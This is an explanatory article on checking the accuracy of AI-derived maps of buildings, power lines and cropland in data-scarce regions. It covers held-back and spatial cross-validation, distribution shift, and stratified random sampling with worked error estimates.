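# Verifying AI-Derived Maps of Buildings, Power Grids and Land Use Where Ground Truth Is Scarce

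## How AI maps of infrastructure are made and why they are hard to check

An AI-derived map shows features that a trained model or an algorithm detected or inferred, usually from satellite images. Over the past decade, companies, universities and public agencies have published such maps of buildings, roads, power lines and land use for most of the inhabited world. In many low-income countries, they are the only detailed maps planners can get. Verifying these maps means comparing them with evidence of what is on the ground, and the countries that most need the maps tend to have the least evidence.

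Health workers planning vaccinations in Équateur Province, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had heard that nobody lived along the Lokoro River because the land flooded and was too hard to reach. Settlement data from GRID3, a programme that maps settlements and population for governments, showed inhabited places there. GRID3 (2026) reported that a team went by boat in 2025, found four villages and gave thirteen children their first vaccine dose. The trip confirmed those four villages, but it could not test whether the data miss others, because a team travels to places where the map shows something.

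Data of this kind are based partly on building footprints, the outlines of single buildings seen from above. GRID3's current layer for Nigeria uses them, along with roads, railways and rivers, to divide settlements into blocks, according to CIESIN's *New Data Offers a Detailed View of Nigeria’s Settlements for Better Planning* (2026). An error in the footprints can therefore carry over into the blocks, and into later work that uses them, before anyone notices it.

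### From satellite image to map

Google's Open Buildings, a free dataset of building footprints that began with Africa, is a good example because its makers described most of the steps they took to produce it.

Mapping starts with images, some with pixels 30 to 50 cm across. Diack (2021), in *Using AI to map Africa's buildings*, reported that most of the 500 million or more buildings in the first version covered less than 20 square metres. A 20-square-metre building fills about 80 pixels at 50 cm. Many global products use coarser images. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalBuildingAtlas*, used 3-metre pixels, at which the same building fills about two. Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPO*, used mosaics with 4.7-metre pixels, at which it fills less than one. Clouds also obscure some images. Zhu and colleagues gathered about 800,000 scenes from 2019 and used 2018 images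 where they found no clear one, so the dates vary even within one map.

People then mark the buildings on a sample of images, and the model learns from these labels. *Mapping Africa's Buildings with Satellite Imagery* (Quinn, 2021) describes 1.75 million buildings labelled by hand in 100,000 images. A round thatched roof looks much like a tree from above, so labellers had to look for paths, clearings and shadows. They also made mistakes, such as overlooking a single building in a mostly empty area, and Quinn named these label errors as one cause of low test scores in rural regions.

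Other producers take their labels from existing datasets. Zhu and colleagues took most of theirs from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-drawn world map, in 107 regions. Of these, 92 were densely built urban areas and 15 were places such as ocean, forest and desert that served as examples of "no building". By that description, neither group includes scattered villages. TEMPO's training targets came from an earlier Google AI product, so its model learned partly from another model's output.

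In training, a neural network adjusts its parameters until its output resembles the labels. Google's network gives each pixel a score for being part of a building, then groups connected high-scoring pixels into separate buildings. Early versions merged neighbouring houses into blobs. Quinn's team therefore gave errors near building edges more weight in training, and removing this change lowered mean average precision (a summary test score between 0 and 1) by 0.33. They also had the trained model label 8.7 million more images and trained a second model on those labels, which reduced false detections. Outsiders cannot rerun any of this, because Google had not published its model, and nor had Microsoft or the mapping company Ecopia, as Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues (2024) noted in *Building footprint data for countries in Africa*.

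Mapmakers then run the trained model over a large area. Google ran its model over 8.6 billion image tiles covering 19.4 million square kilometres, or 64% of Africa, and found 516 million structures. There was one labelled image for every 86,000 tiles. Quinn acknowledged that the training images do not capture the full variety of terrain, atmospheric conditions and lighting in the area mapped.

The model scores each candidate building, and mapmakers choose the score below which they drop a candidate. A higher cut-off removes more false detections but also more real buildings. Google's current version keeps detections that score 0.65 or more, while Zhu and colleagues apply a cut-off of 0.5 to each pixel. Size limits have a similar effect. Overture Maps, a foundation that merges open map data, removed about 98 million small buildings in one month, according to its *2026-04-15 release notes*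 (2026). Its *Buildings Guide* gives a minimum of 10 square metres for AI-detected footprints and states that such rules may discard some valid buildings. The rule probably removes more valid buildings where most buildings are tiny than it does in Europe.

Software then turns the surviving pixels into outlines, or into grid cells that each hold a value such as the share of ground that buildings cover. Zhu and colleagues trained a second network to clean up ragged outlines by showing it originals alongside copies with artificial noise. Straight walls on a finished map come partly from this kind of clean-up, so they are not evidence of accuracy. The same team deleted every outline outside a margin around the built-up land in WorldCover, a separate global land-cover map. This removes false detections in snow and forest, but it can also remove a real hamlet that is missing from WorldCover.

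The last step is merging outlines from different sources. Overture gives priority to OpenStreetMap and other community data and fills the gaps with AI detections. It treats two outlines as the same building if they overlap by more than half of the total area they cover together. GlobalBuildingAtlas starts from Google's outlines in Africa and South America and from OpenStreetMap elsewhere, then adds buildings from whichever second source fits best. Products with different names therefore often contain the same detections, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

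### The main products

Microsoft's building footprints come from images taken between 2014 and 2024, according to the European Environment Agency's *Microsoft Building Footprints* catalogue entry. Microsoft rebuilt the whole set in January 2026. In *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints*, Litwintschik (2026) counted 1.41 billion records and found that about 1.07 billion had no confidence score.

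Meta's *High Resolution Population Density Maps* combine AI-detected buildings with census figures to estimate how many people live in each 30-metre cell.

The Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates how much of each map cell is built up. Its main series runs from 1975 to 2030 in five-year steps, but JRC's *GHS-BUILT-S ARCTIC R2025A* lists only five observed years, the latest being 2018. The other years are modelled. JRC's *Copernicus Exposure Mapping Component Built-up product 2022* (2025) describes a newer package that adds satellite data for 2022.

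Overture's building count changes by millions from month to month for reasons that have little to do with construction. Overture Maps' *2026-08-19 release notes* (2026) report 2.53 billion buildings, 15.6 million fewer than in July, although two of the main sources had grown. Overture Maps' *2026-11-18 release notes* (2026) report that the current release added 10.3 million.

Unlike the others, gridfinder infers the likely routes of medium-voltage lines from night-time lights and roads. These lines, of roughly 10 to 70 kV, carry electricity from the transmission grid towards towns and villages.

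| Product | What it shows | Dates of imagery | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Open Buildings | 1.8 billion outlines with scores; Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America, Caribbean | No date per building; some images several years old when processed | v3, processed May 2023 |
| Microsoft footprints | 1.41 billion outlines; much of the world | 2014–2024 | Rebuilt January 2026 |
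| Meta settlement and population layer | People per 30 m cell; 160+ countries | 2015 for the settlement layer, according to Glazer and colleagues | Distributed through the Humanitarian Data Exchange |
| GHSL | Built-up surface per cell; global | 1975, 1990, 2000, 2014, 2018; 2022 in the newer package | R2023A; EMC-BUILT R2025 |
| TEMPO | Building density and height per 37.6 m cell; global | Quarterly, 2018 to mid-2025 | Public global layer for late 2023 |
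| GlobalBuildingAtlas | 2.75 billion outlines, most with heights | 2019 for its own detections; merged sources vary | 2025 |
| Overture Maps buildings | About 2.5 billion merged outlines; global | Mixed | 2026-11-18.0, monthly |
| gridfinder | Inferred medium-voltage lines | Night-time lights from before 2020 | First published 2020 |

### Why ground truth is scarce

Ground truth is the actual state of a place, as established by a visit or a reliable record made on the spot. Reference data are whatever a map is checked against, and they may contain errors. Research papers often call reference data ground truth. For instance, *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested four products against 1.49 million hand-labelled buildings and called the labels ground truth. Thirty analysts carefully drew the labels on sharp images, and two further rounds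 of review followed. But nobody visited the buildings, and the images date from 2010 to 2020, with a median year of 2017. A house built in 2021 that TEMPO correctly mapped for 2023 would count as an error in such a test.

Africa has no official benchmark for checking building maps. Chamberlain and colleagues wanted to include government building data in their review of the continent but found no openly available national dataset for any country. Zhu and colleagues trained their height model on laser surveys from aircraft, and reported that no such data exist for Africa because the flights are expensive. Electricity utilities usually know roughly where their lines run, but they may treat the records as confidential or may not have updated them since the grid was last extended.

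Google says on its *Open Buildings* page that it left out conflict zones and other sensitive areas to protect people at risk. In the 2022 version of the dataset, Chamberlain and colleagues saw gaps in Mali and South Sudan, and in provinces such as Cabo Delgado in Mozambique and North Kivu in the DRC. Surveyors can rarely work in such places, so maps of them are also hard to check on the ground.

Rapid change also makes these maps hard to check, because a survey of a fast-growing district starts going out of date as soon as it is finished. Diack cited a projection that Africa's cities will gain 950 million people between 2020 and 2050, and noted that over half of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa lived in informal settlements, according to 2018 figures.

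The maps also become outdated, which is easy to mistake for a fault in the model. Google distinguishes detection errors, where the model misread the image, from imagery errors, where the image was old, cloudy or missing. A map can accurately show what was in a 2019 image and still be wrong about the town in 2026, and a better model would not fix that. To tell whether an error comes from the model or from an old image, a checker needs the image date for each building. Of the four datasets that Chamberlain and colleagues reviewed, only Ecopia's supplied it. Google directs users to the historical images in Google Earth Pro, which is practical for checking a village but not a country.

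### Counting the errors

Suppose a checker does have reliable reference data for 10,000 grid cells, of which 200 (2%) contain buildings. An AI-derived map of the area might perform as follows.

| | Cell has a building | Cell is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows a building | 160 | 80 |
| Map shows nothing | 40 | 9,720 |

The 80 are false positives, features on the map that do not exist. Remote-sensing specialists call these commission errors. In Microsoft's data, Litwintschik found boats, shoreline rocks, beach furniture and a stretch of Algerian highway marked as buildings, though he cautioned that such cases might not be widespread. The 40 are false negatives, or omission errors, which are real buildings missing from the map.

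Precision is the share of mapped features that are real, here 160 out of 240, or 67%. Recall is the share of real features that the map contains, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Overlap, also called intersection over union or the Jaccard index, divides what the map and the reference have in common by everything that appears in either, here 160 out of 280, or 57%. Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, here 73%. F1 is higher than overlap unless the map is perfect or has no hits, so an F1 of 73% in one paper and an overlap of 57% in another may describe equally good maps.

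For outlines, the checker must also decide how closely two shapes have to agree to count as the same building, and the usual requirement is an overlap of at least 0.5. In their South American test cities, Zhu and colleagues' map contained 69% as many buildings as the official data, and its built area overlapped the official area by 38%. Yet only about 5% of the official buildings had a matching outline under the 0.5 rule, compared with 72% in North America. Someone estimating total roof area would therefore judge this map very differently from someone counting houses. Zhu and colleagues had no reference data for Africa, but they called the South American results satisfactory and inferred that the African ones would probably be acceptable. The low match rate in South America makes that a weak inference for anyone who needs individual buildings.

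Overall accuracy, the share of all cells that the map gets right, is the most intuitive measure but the least useful one here. The map in the table gets 9,880 of 10,000 cells right, or 98.8%. A blank map, which shows no buildings, gets 9,800 right, or 98%. A map that found 180 of the 200 built cells but had 190 false positives would score 97.9%, below the blank map, though any vaccination team would prefer it. Built land can be an even smaller share in practice. Urban areas, not counting roads, covered 0.6% of the Earth's land in January 2026, according to Spatial Source's *Tracking urban expansion across the globe*, so a blank world map of them would be 99.4% accurate.

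Glazer and colleagues dealt with this by relying on F1 and by measuring density errors only in cells where the reference shows buildings. Excluding the other cells keeps millions of empty ones from lowering the average error, but it also means that a building mapped by mistake in empty desert affects only F1.

Precision also falls as buildings become rarer. The map in the table raises a false alarm in 80 of 9,800 empty cells, about 0.8%. Suppose the same model, with the same recall and false alarm rate, mapped a district where only 20 of 10,000 cells hold buildings. It would find 16 of them and wrongly mark about 81 empty cells, so precision would fall from 67% to roughly 16%. At the same rates, precision would exceed 98% in a suburb with buildings in 4,000 of the 10,000 cells. A precision figure from a town is therefore a poor guide to precision in the thinly settled country around it.

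## Test scores on held-back data and why they can mislead

Most accuracy figures for AI-derived maps come from tests on held-back data. The mapmakers train the model on some of their labelled images, then compare its output on the rest with the labels. A score on the training images would mean little, because a model can partly memorise them. In *Scalable Geospatial Data Generation Using AlphaEarth Foundations Model* (2025), Houriez, Pilarski and colleagues found that a model got 97% of its training pixels right but only 81% of held-back ones.

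Careful teams split the labels three ways. They train on the largest part, use another part to choose between versions of the model, and save the rest for one final test. If they choose the version that scores best on the test images, its score is partly luck and comes out too high. When labels are scarce, teams often use cross-validation. They divide the labels into, say, ten parts, train the model ten times, test it each time on a different part left out of training, and combine the results. Every label is then used for both training and testing.

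Both methods measure how well the model does in places like the held-back ones. Whether the score also holds for the finished map depends on where the held-back places are.

### How Google tested Open Buildings

In *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021) tested Google's detector on 1,920 images containing 80,672 labelled buildings. They chose 47 test regions by hand, because most randomly chosen images of Africa contain no buildings. The regions include countryside, towns, cities, informal settlements and refugee facilities.

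The team plotted precision and recall separately for each settlement type and for individual regions, then looked at the detections where scores were low. In Timbuktu, roofs barely stood out from the surrounding sand. In Cairo, the model tended to split large buildings into several. In Tuelo, Sierra Leone, and Macia, Mozambique, labellers had missed some of the few buildings in the images, so a correct detection there could count as a false positive. Facebook's mapping team had earlier found its labellers only about 85% accurate, and wrote separate labelling rules for training and test images (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Building Detection from Satellite Images on a Global Scale*).

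The test images are also far more crowded than the land Google mapped. Each covers 9 hectares and holds 42 buildings on average, while the same area in the first version of Open Buildings holds about 2.4. Crowded images are sensible for measuring recall, since an image without buildings can't show whether the model misses any. But precision on these images probably overstates precision across the continent, where buildings are rarer.

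Another set of 0.9 million images, a by-product of quality checks at Google Maps, covers much more of Africa. Each image is centred on one candidate building, and a person judged whether a building was there. About an eighth of the images had none. Sirko and colleagues used these judgements to work out the minimum confidence score needed in each region for 80%, 85% or 90% of the remaining detections to be correct. Because every image started from a detection, the set cannot reveal buildings that were never detected, so it measures precision but not recall. The team said they did not know how the cut-offs affect recall. The evidence is therefore thinnest on missed buildings in the countryside, which matter a great deal to a vaccination team.

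### Why a random split gives a high score

Sirko and colleagues do not describe any rule for keeping training images away from the test regions. This matters because nearby places tend to resemble each other, a property called spatial autocorrelation. Two images of places a kilometre apart often show the same roofing material, soil and crops, and may come from the same satellite pass. If a team splits its images at random, many test images will be nearly identical to training images.

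This would do little harm if labels were spread evenly over the area to be mapped, since most of the map would then lie near a label too. But labels cluster where they are easy to get. The field data behind many global environmental maps come mainly from Europe and North America, and from heavily studied sites there, as Meyer and Pebesma noted in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* (2022). Building labels can be just as uneven. Those that Zhu and colleagues took from OpenStreetMap came mostly from dense urban areas. A random split of clustered labels therefore tests the model closer to its training data than most of the map is.

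Ploton, Mortier and colleagues measured how much this can matter for predictions of forest biomass, the weight of trees per hectare, in central Africa (*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, 2020). They averaged logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries into 1-kilometre pixels. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36 variables describing climate, terrain, soil and the light the forest reflects.

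In ordinary ten-part cross-validation with a random split, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. The team then used spatial cross-validation, also called a blocked test, in which they grouped the same pixels into 44 geographic clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held back one whole cluster at a time. The variation explained fell to 14% and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes, only slightly better than the 82-tonne error from guessing the average everywhere.

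For each of 1,000 test pixels, the team also removed all training data within a given radius and retrained the model, increasing the radius in steps of 10 km up to 150 km. With no data removed, the model explained about 50% of the variation. At about 50 km from the nearest training pixel it explained 15%, and beyond 100 km it explained almost nothing.

Another random forest given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the full model. The team could also predict the coordinates from the 36 variables, with a typical error of only about 25 km. They concluded that the full model was in effect locating each pixel and returning the biomass of its neighbours. A random split could not reveal this because nearly every test pixel had neighbours in the training data.

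Buildings are probably easier to map than forest biomass. Satellite measurements like the ones Ploton's team used stop responding to biomass at around 100 tonnes per hectare, and these forests average almost 300, so the model had little real signal to learn from. Roofs, by contrast, are visible in 50 cm images. The gap between the two kinds of test also varies among forest maps. For a carbon map of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, *Spatial Distribution of Carbon Stored in Forests* gives an error of 61 tonnes per hectare when the mapmakers sampled their test data by plot and 70 when they sampled by latitude. That is a 15% increase, compared with 37% in Ploton's experiment. Sirko and colleagues don't report both scores for buildings, and the gap for buildings can't be inferred from the forest figures.

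### The dispute over blocked tests

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that blocked tests instead underestimate accuracy. Holding back a whole block forces the model to predict far from any training data, while much of the mapped area may be close to some. The block may also contain the only examples of a particular environment. The test score then reflects a gap in the training data that the final model, trained on all the data, would not have.

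They supported this with a simulation. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area in the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any new map exactly. They drew 500 pixels, trained a model on them, and compared the resulting map's real error with each test's estimate, then repeated this 500 times. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the pixels were evenly spread but too optimistic when they were clustered. The two blocked tests were too pessimistic in both cases.

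Ploton's team had guarded against part of this objection by discarding, in their distance experiment, any test pixel whose climate, terrain or reflectance fell outside the range of the remaining training data. The rest of the disagreement depends on how far the mapped places lie from the labelled ones, which varies from map to map. Meyer and Pebesma argued that a test should recreate the situations in which the model makes its real predictions. If a map extends 300 km beyond the nearest label, the test should include distances of 300 km. When all the labels come from a single cluster, no way of splitting them can include such distances.

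Four of the five researchers on *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) had also written the objection, and their results softened it. The team ran a similar simulation for biomass and soil carbon in western Europe with five different layouts of sample points. For moderately clustered points, they recommended keeping the random split but giving more weight to errors in sparsely sampled areas. In the layout that copied the clusters and gaps in Ploton's African data, the blocked test came closest to the real error but was still biased.

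Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, rebuilt the Amazon simulation to try a third approach, which matches distances. The method calculates the distance from each map pixel to the nearest label. It then divides the labels so that the distances between held-back labels and their nearest training labels follow the same pattern. The result is close to a random split where labels are evenly spread and close to a blocked split where there are large gaps. The method gave reliable estimates in three of the four layouts they tried, but failed when the model had to map a separate region with no labels.

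The table summarises what these simulations found for each kind of test.

| Where the labels are | Random split | Blocked split | Distance-matched split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the mapped area | About right | Too pessimistic | About right |
| Clustered in parts of it | Too optimistic | Usually too pessimistic; closest to the truth when clustering is extreme | About right |
| All in another region | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |

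The bottom row applies to a country that has supplied no labels of its own. For such a country, even the test that Wadoux and colleagues considered too harsh is too lenient.

### Moving a model to new territory

Distribution shift is a difference between the places that supplied a model's training or test data and the places where people use the model. The terrain, building materials or image quality may differ.

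In 2018 Development Seed, a mapping company, ran one detector of high-voltage towers over the whole of Pakistan, Nigeria and Zambia for the World Bank. The detector worked much better in the parts of each country where its training images came from. In Nigeria, those images came from the south-eastern rainforest, and the detector produced many false positives across the central savannah, where cracked grey rock covers much of the ground. In Pakistan, results were fairly good in the mountainous desert and poor in the eastern farmland, which had supplied no training images. Zambia had the best results, but the detector produced more false positives where images were blurry or discoloured, and it also did poorly on land burned by wildfire. A model can therefore lack relevant training data for parts of a country even when it was trained on images from that country.

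Development Seed could see these errors without any reference data, because a real power line appears on the map as a thin chain of towers, while false positives appear as blobs. A sharp boundary between areas of high and low detection density often indicated a fault in the images. This kind of inspection takes little effort, but it works better for false positives than for omissions. A gap in a chain may indicate a missed tower, but the map shows no sign of a line that the model missed altogether.

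Houriez and colleagues measured the decline with distance. They used AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that condenses a year of satellite data into 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel, to extend a United States vegetation map into Canada. They trained simpler models on those numbers in Alaska and the northern states, then tested the models on two 90 km strips of Canada, one along the southern border and one along the Alaskan border, for which the American map's makers had also published labels.

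With 13 vegetation types, accuracy fell from 81% on held-back American tiles to 73% in Canada. With 80 types, it fell from 71% to 48%. The American scores were also misleading for comparing models. With 80 types, a random forest beat a neural network by 71% to 66% on the American tiles, but both scored 48% in Canada.

Some of that drop may come from errors in the labels, which are themselves the output of a model. The American vegetation map changes abruptly at Canada's southern border, and the team thought the break was artificial. In the strip beside Alaska, where there is no such break, accuracy with 13 types was 83%, slightly above the score on held-back American tiles. But the border cannot explain the decline in the states south of the training area, where the accuracy of one 13-type model was 76% in the nearest band of latitude, 69% in the next and 55% in the farthest, all within about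 900 km.

Testing a model on a neighbouring settlement is a milder test. Fobi Nsutezo, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *PGRID*, trained models to find electricity poles and lines in drone images of the Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya, then tested them on the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement. The images came from a single mapping campaign and had 6 cm pixels. The training data contained 863 poles and the test data 636. The best F1 score for poles was 0.71, counting a detection within 10 metres as a match. The best for lines was 0.82, with a 2-metre margin on each side.

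Two quite different maps got the same pole score of 0.71. In one part of Kalobeyei, a version of the model had a precision of 82% and a recall of 63%, so it missed more than a third of the poles. In another part, a smaller version had a precision of 64% and a recall of 80%, so more than a third of its detections matched no labelled pole. A planner using the first map would underestimate the existing network, while one using the second would count on poles that may not exist.

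Two features of the test biased the line score in opposite directions. In one area, mappers had drawn lines between poles where the images showed no wire, which lowered the model's score. The team also compared three settings of the line model on Kalobeyei, the test settlement, and kept the best one, which tends to raise the score. The experiment shows that a few hundred labels can be enough to map a neighboring settlement from the same set of images, but it is weak evidence that the same would hold for a camp in another country, with different poles and a different drone.

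*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) presents a worldwide test for several infrastructure types. It uses 18,756 image tiles labelled from OpenStreetMap, each 600 metres across with 10-metre pixels. The team divided the globe into 200 km blocks and assigned whole blocks to training, validation or testing in a 70/15/15 split. The best model reached an average F1 of 57.9% over ten classes. The F1 for airports was 85.3%, but no model exceeded 38.8% on transmission substations or 33.0% on distribution substations.

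The team reported that 46.5% of tiles fell into a different part under blocking than under a random split, and gave this as evidence that a random split would have leaked information. Two unrelated 70/15/15 splits would differ on the same share of tiles by chance, because they put a tile in the same part with probability 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%. Blocking is still a reasonable precaution, but the team would need to compare scores under both kinds of split to show that it mattered.

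The benchmark is also easier than mapping a new country in some ways. Every continent supplied both training and test blocks, and the team acknowledged that it had not held back whole continents. Each tile is centred on a known facility, so a model has to identify the type of facility but never has to find one in empty land. One of the models, SatlasPretrain, was pretrained on OpenStreetMap labels covering eight of the ten classes. Those labels may have included some of the test facilities, and splitting the data into geographic blocks cannot prevent that kind of leak.

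Poor labels, by contrast, probably lowered the power scores. When the team checked power facilities in Maine and New Hampshire against official maps, they could clearly classify only 42% of substations as transmission or distribution. Models in the benchmark have to make that distinction from 10-metre pixels, where the two kinds look almost identical.

### What a held-back test can support

Held-back scores are most reliable for comparing models that use the same blocks and labels, because faults in the data then affect all of them. Even then, the labels can favor one type of model. Houriez and colleagues suspected that their random forest, which is built from decision trees, did well partly because decision trees had also produced the labels.

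A score is also fair evidence about places that resemble the test places, and it is more useful when the map's makers report it by region. Meyer and Pebesma pointed out that a single global figure averages away differences between continents and climate zones. Google's results by region give a planner in northern Mali a reason to distrust detections in desert towns, which an average over all 47 regions would have hidden. Anyone relying on a published score should find out how far the test places were from the training data, how densely built they were and who labelled them.

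If a country supplied no labels, a test score from other countries is probably an upper limit on the map's accuracy there. Splitting the existing labels differently cannot make up for having none from that country. Linnenbrink and Wadoux disagree about blocked tests, but both say an unbiased accuracy figure requires checks at locations chosen at random from the mapped area.

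## Checking a sample of places by hand

To get an unbiased estimate of a finished map's accuracy, a checker picks random locations on it, finds out what is at each one and compares the findings with the map. The checker usually looks at a sharp satellite image of each location, because visiting hundreds of them is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

The checker must draw a probability sample, in which every location has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) says it is hard to imagine rigorous research without known chances. The checker uses them to work out how much of the map each sampled location represents, so a cell with a 1 in 1,400 chance of selection represents 1,400 cells. The method is valid regardless of how the model works or how far its training labels were from the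 mapped places, so the dispute about blocked tests does not arise.

Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, treat scores on held-back data as evidence about the model and use "validation" only for independent checks of the map itself. They also advise against setting aside part of a random training sample for the final check, because any systematic mistakes in the labels would affect both the model and the check.

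### From 1,000 checks to a whole map

Suppose a map divides a district into 1,000,000 cells and marks 20,000 of them as built. If a checker drew 1,000 cells at random, only about 20 would be marked as built, which is too few to judge that group. So the checker splits the map into two groups, called strata, and draws 300 cells from those marked built and 700 from those marked empty. The checker finds buildings in 270 of the 300 cells marked built and in seven of the 700 marked empty.

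| Stratum | Cells on the map | Cells checked | Checked cells with a building | Estimated cells with a building | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked built | 20,000 | 300 | 270 (90%) | 18,000 | 347 |
| Marked empty | 980,000 | 700 | 7 (1%) | 9,800 | 3,688 |
| Whole map | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | | 27,800 | 3,704 |

For each stratum, let N be the number of cells on the map, n the number checked, and p the share of checked cells that hold a building. The formulas below are from Olofsson and colleagues, written for two strata and in cells instead of shares of the map.

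Estimated cells with a building: A = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ = 18,000 + 9,800 = 27,800

Standard error in each stratum: s = N × √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

Standard error of the total: √(s₁² + s₂²) = 3,704

Recall: R = N₁p₁ / A = 18,000 / 27,800 = 65%

Standard error of recall: √((1 − R)²s₁² + R²s₂²) / A = 8.6 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This gives a true built area of about 27,800 cells, plus or minus 7,300. Recall is between 48% and 82%, and precision is 90%, plus or minus 3.4 points. A planner who counted the cells marked as built would get 20,000, more than a quarter below the estimated area.

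Overall accuracy is 98.8%, but a map with no buildings marked would score 97.2%. Calculating recall from the raw counts gives the wrong answer, 97% (the map had marked 270 of the 277 cells where checkers found buildings), because each checked cell in the empty stratum represents 1,400 cells and each one in the built stratum represents only 67.

### Where to spend the checks

The seven missed cells account for nearly all the uncertainty. If the sample had happened to include four missed cells instead of seven, the estimate would be 23,600 built cells and a recall of 76%. With eleven, it would be 33,400 and 54%. Checking more of the cells marked as built would hardly help, since examining all 20,000 would only shrink the margin on the total from 7,300 to 7,200.

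The formula is also rough when the checkers find so few misses. An exact calculation for seven misses in 700 checked cells gives a lopsided range of about 22,000 to 38,000 built cells. If the checkers had found no misses in those 700 cells, the formula would give a recall of 100% with no uncertainty, even though the map could still have missed as many as 4,200 cells.

The total number of checks is a poor guide to how much a study can establish. Suppose a checker wants to estimate overall accuracy to within 2 percentage points. The planning formula in Olofsson and colleagues gives a sample of 107 cells, which would contain about one missed building. Estimating recall to within 10 points would require checking about 2,000 cells that the map marks as empty.

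Olofsson and colleagues suggest giving each rare class 50 to 100 checks and spreading the rest in proportion to area. In their hypothetical map of deforestation, as in the district above, recall is much less certain than precision. Precision is 88%, give or take 7 points, and recall is 75%, give or take 21. Stehman's *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) points out that a large sample in the rare class narrows the margin on precision but is not necessarily good for estimating area. In the district, moving 200 checks from the built stratum to the empty one would cut the margin on built area from 7,300 to 6,500 cells but widen the margin on precision from 3.4 to 5.9 points. A poor allocation widens the margins but does not bias the estimates.

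A better use of the same effort is to check more densely where the map is likely to have missed buildings. Sialelli and colleagues recommend a method that Olofsson and others proposed for rare classes, which samples the land around mapped areas as a separate stratum. Suppose 50,000 of the district's cells mapped as empty lie next to mapped settlements and contain six out of every seven missed cells. With 200 checks there and 500 in the remaining land mapped as empty, the margin of error on built area would fall to about 4,100 cells. Without the extra stratum, reaching that margin would take about 2,200 checks of cells mapped as empty instead of 700.

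The gain depends on guessing correctly where the misses are. If they were all isolated hamlets far from any mapped settlement, the same design would do worse than the simple one, with a margin of about 8,400. A vaccination team is looking for exactly those hamlets, so its extra stratum should probably come from other evidence of habitation.

### Cropland in eight African countries

Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, checked 11 public maps at points drawn at random within the borders of seven countries. In Mali, where cropland is rare, they first split the country into four strata by how green the vegetation was. At least two people judged each point without knowing what any map showed there. They looked for signs of sowing, growth or harvest in monthly satellite images of the growing season, and in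 sharper images where available. The final set had 3,386 points.

The table gives the average scores of the 11 maps and a twelfth that the team made by majority vote among them.

| Country | Points | Points on cropland | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 107 | 43 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Tanzania | 1,201 | 431 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Malawi | 154 | 31 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
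| Togo | 182 | 51 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Zambia | 489 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Kenya | 573 | 36 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Uganda | 233 | 26 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Mali | 447 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Both the kind and the amount of error differ by country. In Tanzania, nearly all the land that the maps marked as cropland was cropland, but they missed about half of the real cropland. In Kenya, the maps included most of the real cropland, but more than half of the land they marked as cropland was something else. Adding up the mapped fields would tend to underestimate farmland in Tanzania and overestimate it in Kenya, so no single correction factor would fix both.

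In Mali, the map from Esri, a mapping software company, marked all 447 points as non-crop, so it was in effect the blank map described earlier. It was correct at about 98% of the points.

No map was best everywhere. WorldCover and GLAD, a cropland map made from 30-metre images, had the highest average F1, at 0.65. The majority vote scored the same, which the team attributed to the maps making many of the same mistakes. In every country, all 11 maps agreed on cropland in at most 0.5% of pixels. Kerner and colleagues suggested that future checks take more samples where the maps disagree, which would be one way to find omissions without guessing where they are.

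Some of the study's scores rest on very few points. Mali had ten on cropland, and the standard error of its average F1 is 0.22, as large as the score itself. The team also discarded every point on which the labellers disagreed, which made the labels cleaner but excluded places that people find hard to read. Models probably do worse on those places too, so the published scores are likely to be somewhat too high. Olofsson and colleagues advise checkers to report what share of the sample they could not label, so that readers can judge the effect.

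A later project, WorldCereal, checked its maps on a larger scale. According to Sialelli and colleagues, its team drew 50,000 sites at random around the world before making the maps and had several experts interpret each one. The experts could tell from the images whether land was cropland, but they could not reliably identify which crop was growing. For crop types, the team instead used street-level photographs where they existed and reported the result as agreement, not accuracy.

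### When the labels are wrong

Random sampling doesn't correct the mistakes people can make when they interpret images. Sialelli and colleagues cite reports of interpreters disagreeing on 30% or more of locations. Interpreters can also agree and both be wrong, so Olofsson and colleagues distinguish variability, where interpreters give different answers, from bias, where their answers are wrong. Variability is easy to measure by having several people label the same places, but measuring bias requires a more reliable source than an interpreter, such as a site visit.

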